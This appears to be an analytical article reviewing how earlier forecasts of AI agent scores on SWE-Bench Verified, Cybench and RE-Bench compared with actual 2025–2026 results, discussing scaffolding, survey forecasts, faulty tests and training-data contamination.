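RE-Bench is the weakest comparison. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Google DeepMind left out the other two because they need internet access (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The agent made 16 two-hour attempts at each task. The testers counted its best attempt on four tasks and the average on the fifth, where the agent cannot see its own score and so could not choose its best attempt. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three, so its progress was much less even than a single average suggests. But Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might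 have beaten 1.13 if someone had tested them.

The two series also started from different scores. The survey listed a best score of 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end of 2024, whereas the highest score for that model in the paper's data was 0.51. Pimpale and colleagues scaled their RE-Bench curve to level off at 1.67, and on that curve, the progress that raises a score from 0.51 to 0.73 would raise 0.61 to about 0.84. The different starting score therefore explains roughly 0.11 of the 0.40 error.

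### The survey

The survey's median answers were about as accurate as the paper's high-elicitation forecasts on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, and far more accurate on RE-Bench.

The respondents were not typical of the public. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They also saw on the survey page that OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. The paper did not use that result, and the newest model in its own agent runs was o1.

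The respondents with the highest RE-Bench forecasts argued that reasoning models would suit the tasks, that developers would optimise heavily for this kind of work, and that agents could learn from quick feedback. A curve fitted to eight older models could not reflect any of this. But some forecasts were higher than the best achievable score, which the survey page listed as 1.82 on average.

On Cybench, the paper's extrapolation came four points closer to the actual score than the respondents' median forecast. Many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would bring scrutiny, but Anthropic published them. Some respondents also judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend.

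Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer. About 87% of these intervals contained the result on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench, so they were slightly too wide, but only 70% did on Cybench.

### When agents reached the thresholds

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Threshold | Expected | Reached by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | High | 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month late |
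| SWE-Bench Verified | Low | 90% | January 2028 | June 2026 | 19 months early |
| Cybench | High | 90% | December 2026 | February 2026 | 10 months early |
| Cybench | Low | 90% | June 2027 | February 2026 | 16 months early |
| RE-Bench | Low | 1.0 | December 2026 | November 2025 | 13 months early |

The high-elicitation forecast's date for SWE-Bench Verified was almost exactly right, although scores did not follow the predicted curve. The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026, well below the curve. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 93.9% in April, which was above it.

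The April date depends on what counts as available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, but the company gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. A public model passed 90% by June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Fable 5.

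Vals AI got that score with mini-SWE-agent, so Fable 5 also determines the date for the low-elicitation forecast. By September, ten models had scored above 90% with the same scaffold, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at 97.0%. One of the ten, GLM 5.3 Flash, cost about two cents per issue. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

Vals AI also breaks the scores down by how long each issue would take a person to fix. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of all the issues and Fable 5 solved 95.0%, an increase of 93 issues. More than half of the newly solved issues would take a person 15 minutes to an hour. Among the 42 issues that would take one to four hours, the share solved rose from 40% to 93%. Fable 5 also solved all three issues that would take more than four hours, none of which Opus 4.5 had solved.

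In February 2026, two months before the start of the paper's 95% interval, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of 93% on Cybench with one attempt per task, and 100% with 30 attempts. But Anthropic tested the model on only 37 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other three, its single-attempt score on the full benchmark would have been 86%, so it may not have reached 90%.

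The RE-Bench date falls within its interval, but that interval was nearly eight years long.

### The flaws of SWE-Bench Verified

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, whose screening it had paid for.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 issues that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the issues. In one issue from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the description. An agent that fixes the problem but names its function something else fails. In another issue, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

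These were the issues o3 did worst on, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the 87% forecast.

Epoch AI had doubted that faults explained why scores stopped near 80%, because it estimated the error rate at only 5% to 10%. In its own runs, 87% of the issues had been solved by at least one model. By that count, one agent would have had to solve every issue that any of those models had solved to score 87%.

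OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that the issues or their solutions were in the models' training data. This is hard to avoid because the code and its history are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each issue for up to 15 turns, and all three produced details that should not have been available to them. GPT-5.2 described one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix from little more than the issue's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

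In a later result, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 issues, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged faulty. Perhaps the newest models are better at guessing what a hidden test checks for, or the faults were less serious than the reviewers thought. An obvious third possibility is that the models had memorized the solutions.

Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Anthropic examined it in Mythos Preview and concluded that it did not account for the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark where OpenAI found much less contamination, scores rose from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 77.8% for Mythos Preview, a bigger jump than on SWE-Bench Verified.

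Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so we can't say whether the 87% forecast would have looked more or less accurate on a version of the benchmark without these problems.

### Why the forecasts missed

Pimpale et al. had named weak elicitation and reasoning models as reasons their forecasts might be too low. Weak elicitation may explain most of the error in the 54% forecast. Their scaffold got 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's own simple scaffold got 49% from the same model. Going from 33% to 54% is a rise of about 0.87 in log-odds. The same rise from 49% leads to about 70%, four to seven points below the actual result. This rough calculation assumes that a better scaffold would have helped every model equally and that Anthropic's scaffold is comparable to mini-SWE-agent. But it suggests that the models improved only somewhat faster than the trend, and that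 their scaffold's 50-message limit and unpolished tools caused much of the error.

The high-elicitation forecast, by contrast, was too high. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a gap of 33 points between plain and polished scaffolds in January 2026, but the best scores of each kind differed by four to seven points. Polished scaffolds had mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer had, so extending the old gap inflated the forecast. Faster progress in the models partly offset this error.

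Other tests also show the gap closing. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's coding product Codex with a bare command line. Codex raised GPT-5's score by 25 points but GPT-5.4's by only four. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 to 15 points, so weaker models continue to benefit. In Vals AI's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, though the Codex runs cost half as much and may have stopped sooner.

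Even with a plain scaffold, scores depend on how well it is built. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which the same models scored significantly higher.

Elicitation explains less of the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench. Reasoning training is a plausible cause, since nearly all the leading models of late 2025 were trained to reason at length. But developers were also training models for particular kinds of agent work, and the two effects are hard to separate. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it was deliberately improving its models' defensive security skills, which overlap with what Cybench tests.

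Training of this kind would invalidate the second step of the method, which predicts benchmark scores from Elo ratings. In the paper's data, GPT-4o had almost the same rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved only 20.6% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with Claude's 33%. The gap is 0.64 in log-odds, about three quarters of the paper's predicted rise from Claude's score to January 2026. If other developers merely caught up with Anthropic in training agents, scores could rise a lot while chat ratings stayed the same.

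The first step, predicting Elo from date, could also have been wrong. At the pace in the worked example, the best model of January 2026 would be 86 points ahead of o1 and win about 62% of votes against it. Checking this requires a single Arena ranking that includes both models, because ratings from different dates are not comparable. The agent scores can't be used to check it, because a faster rise in Elo and a better agent at the same Elo would affect them in the same way.

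Even a ranking of that kind would need caution. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings raises a developer's published rating without improving its model. This would tend to make forecasts from Elo too high, so it can't explain why most of these forecasts were too low.

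### What forecasters use in place of Elo

Forecasters now have two measures that depend less on chat performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Unlike PC-1, it does not require every model to have a score on every benchmark, and new, harder tests can replace old ones.

METR measures its time horizon directly on agent tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It has no fixed maximum, but METR needs longer tasks to measure it as agents improve.

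Neither measure necessarily follows a steady trend. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch index, and in April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend of its earlier models.
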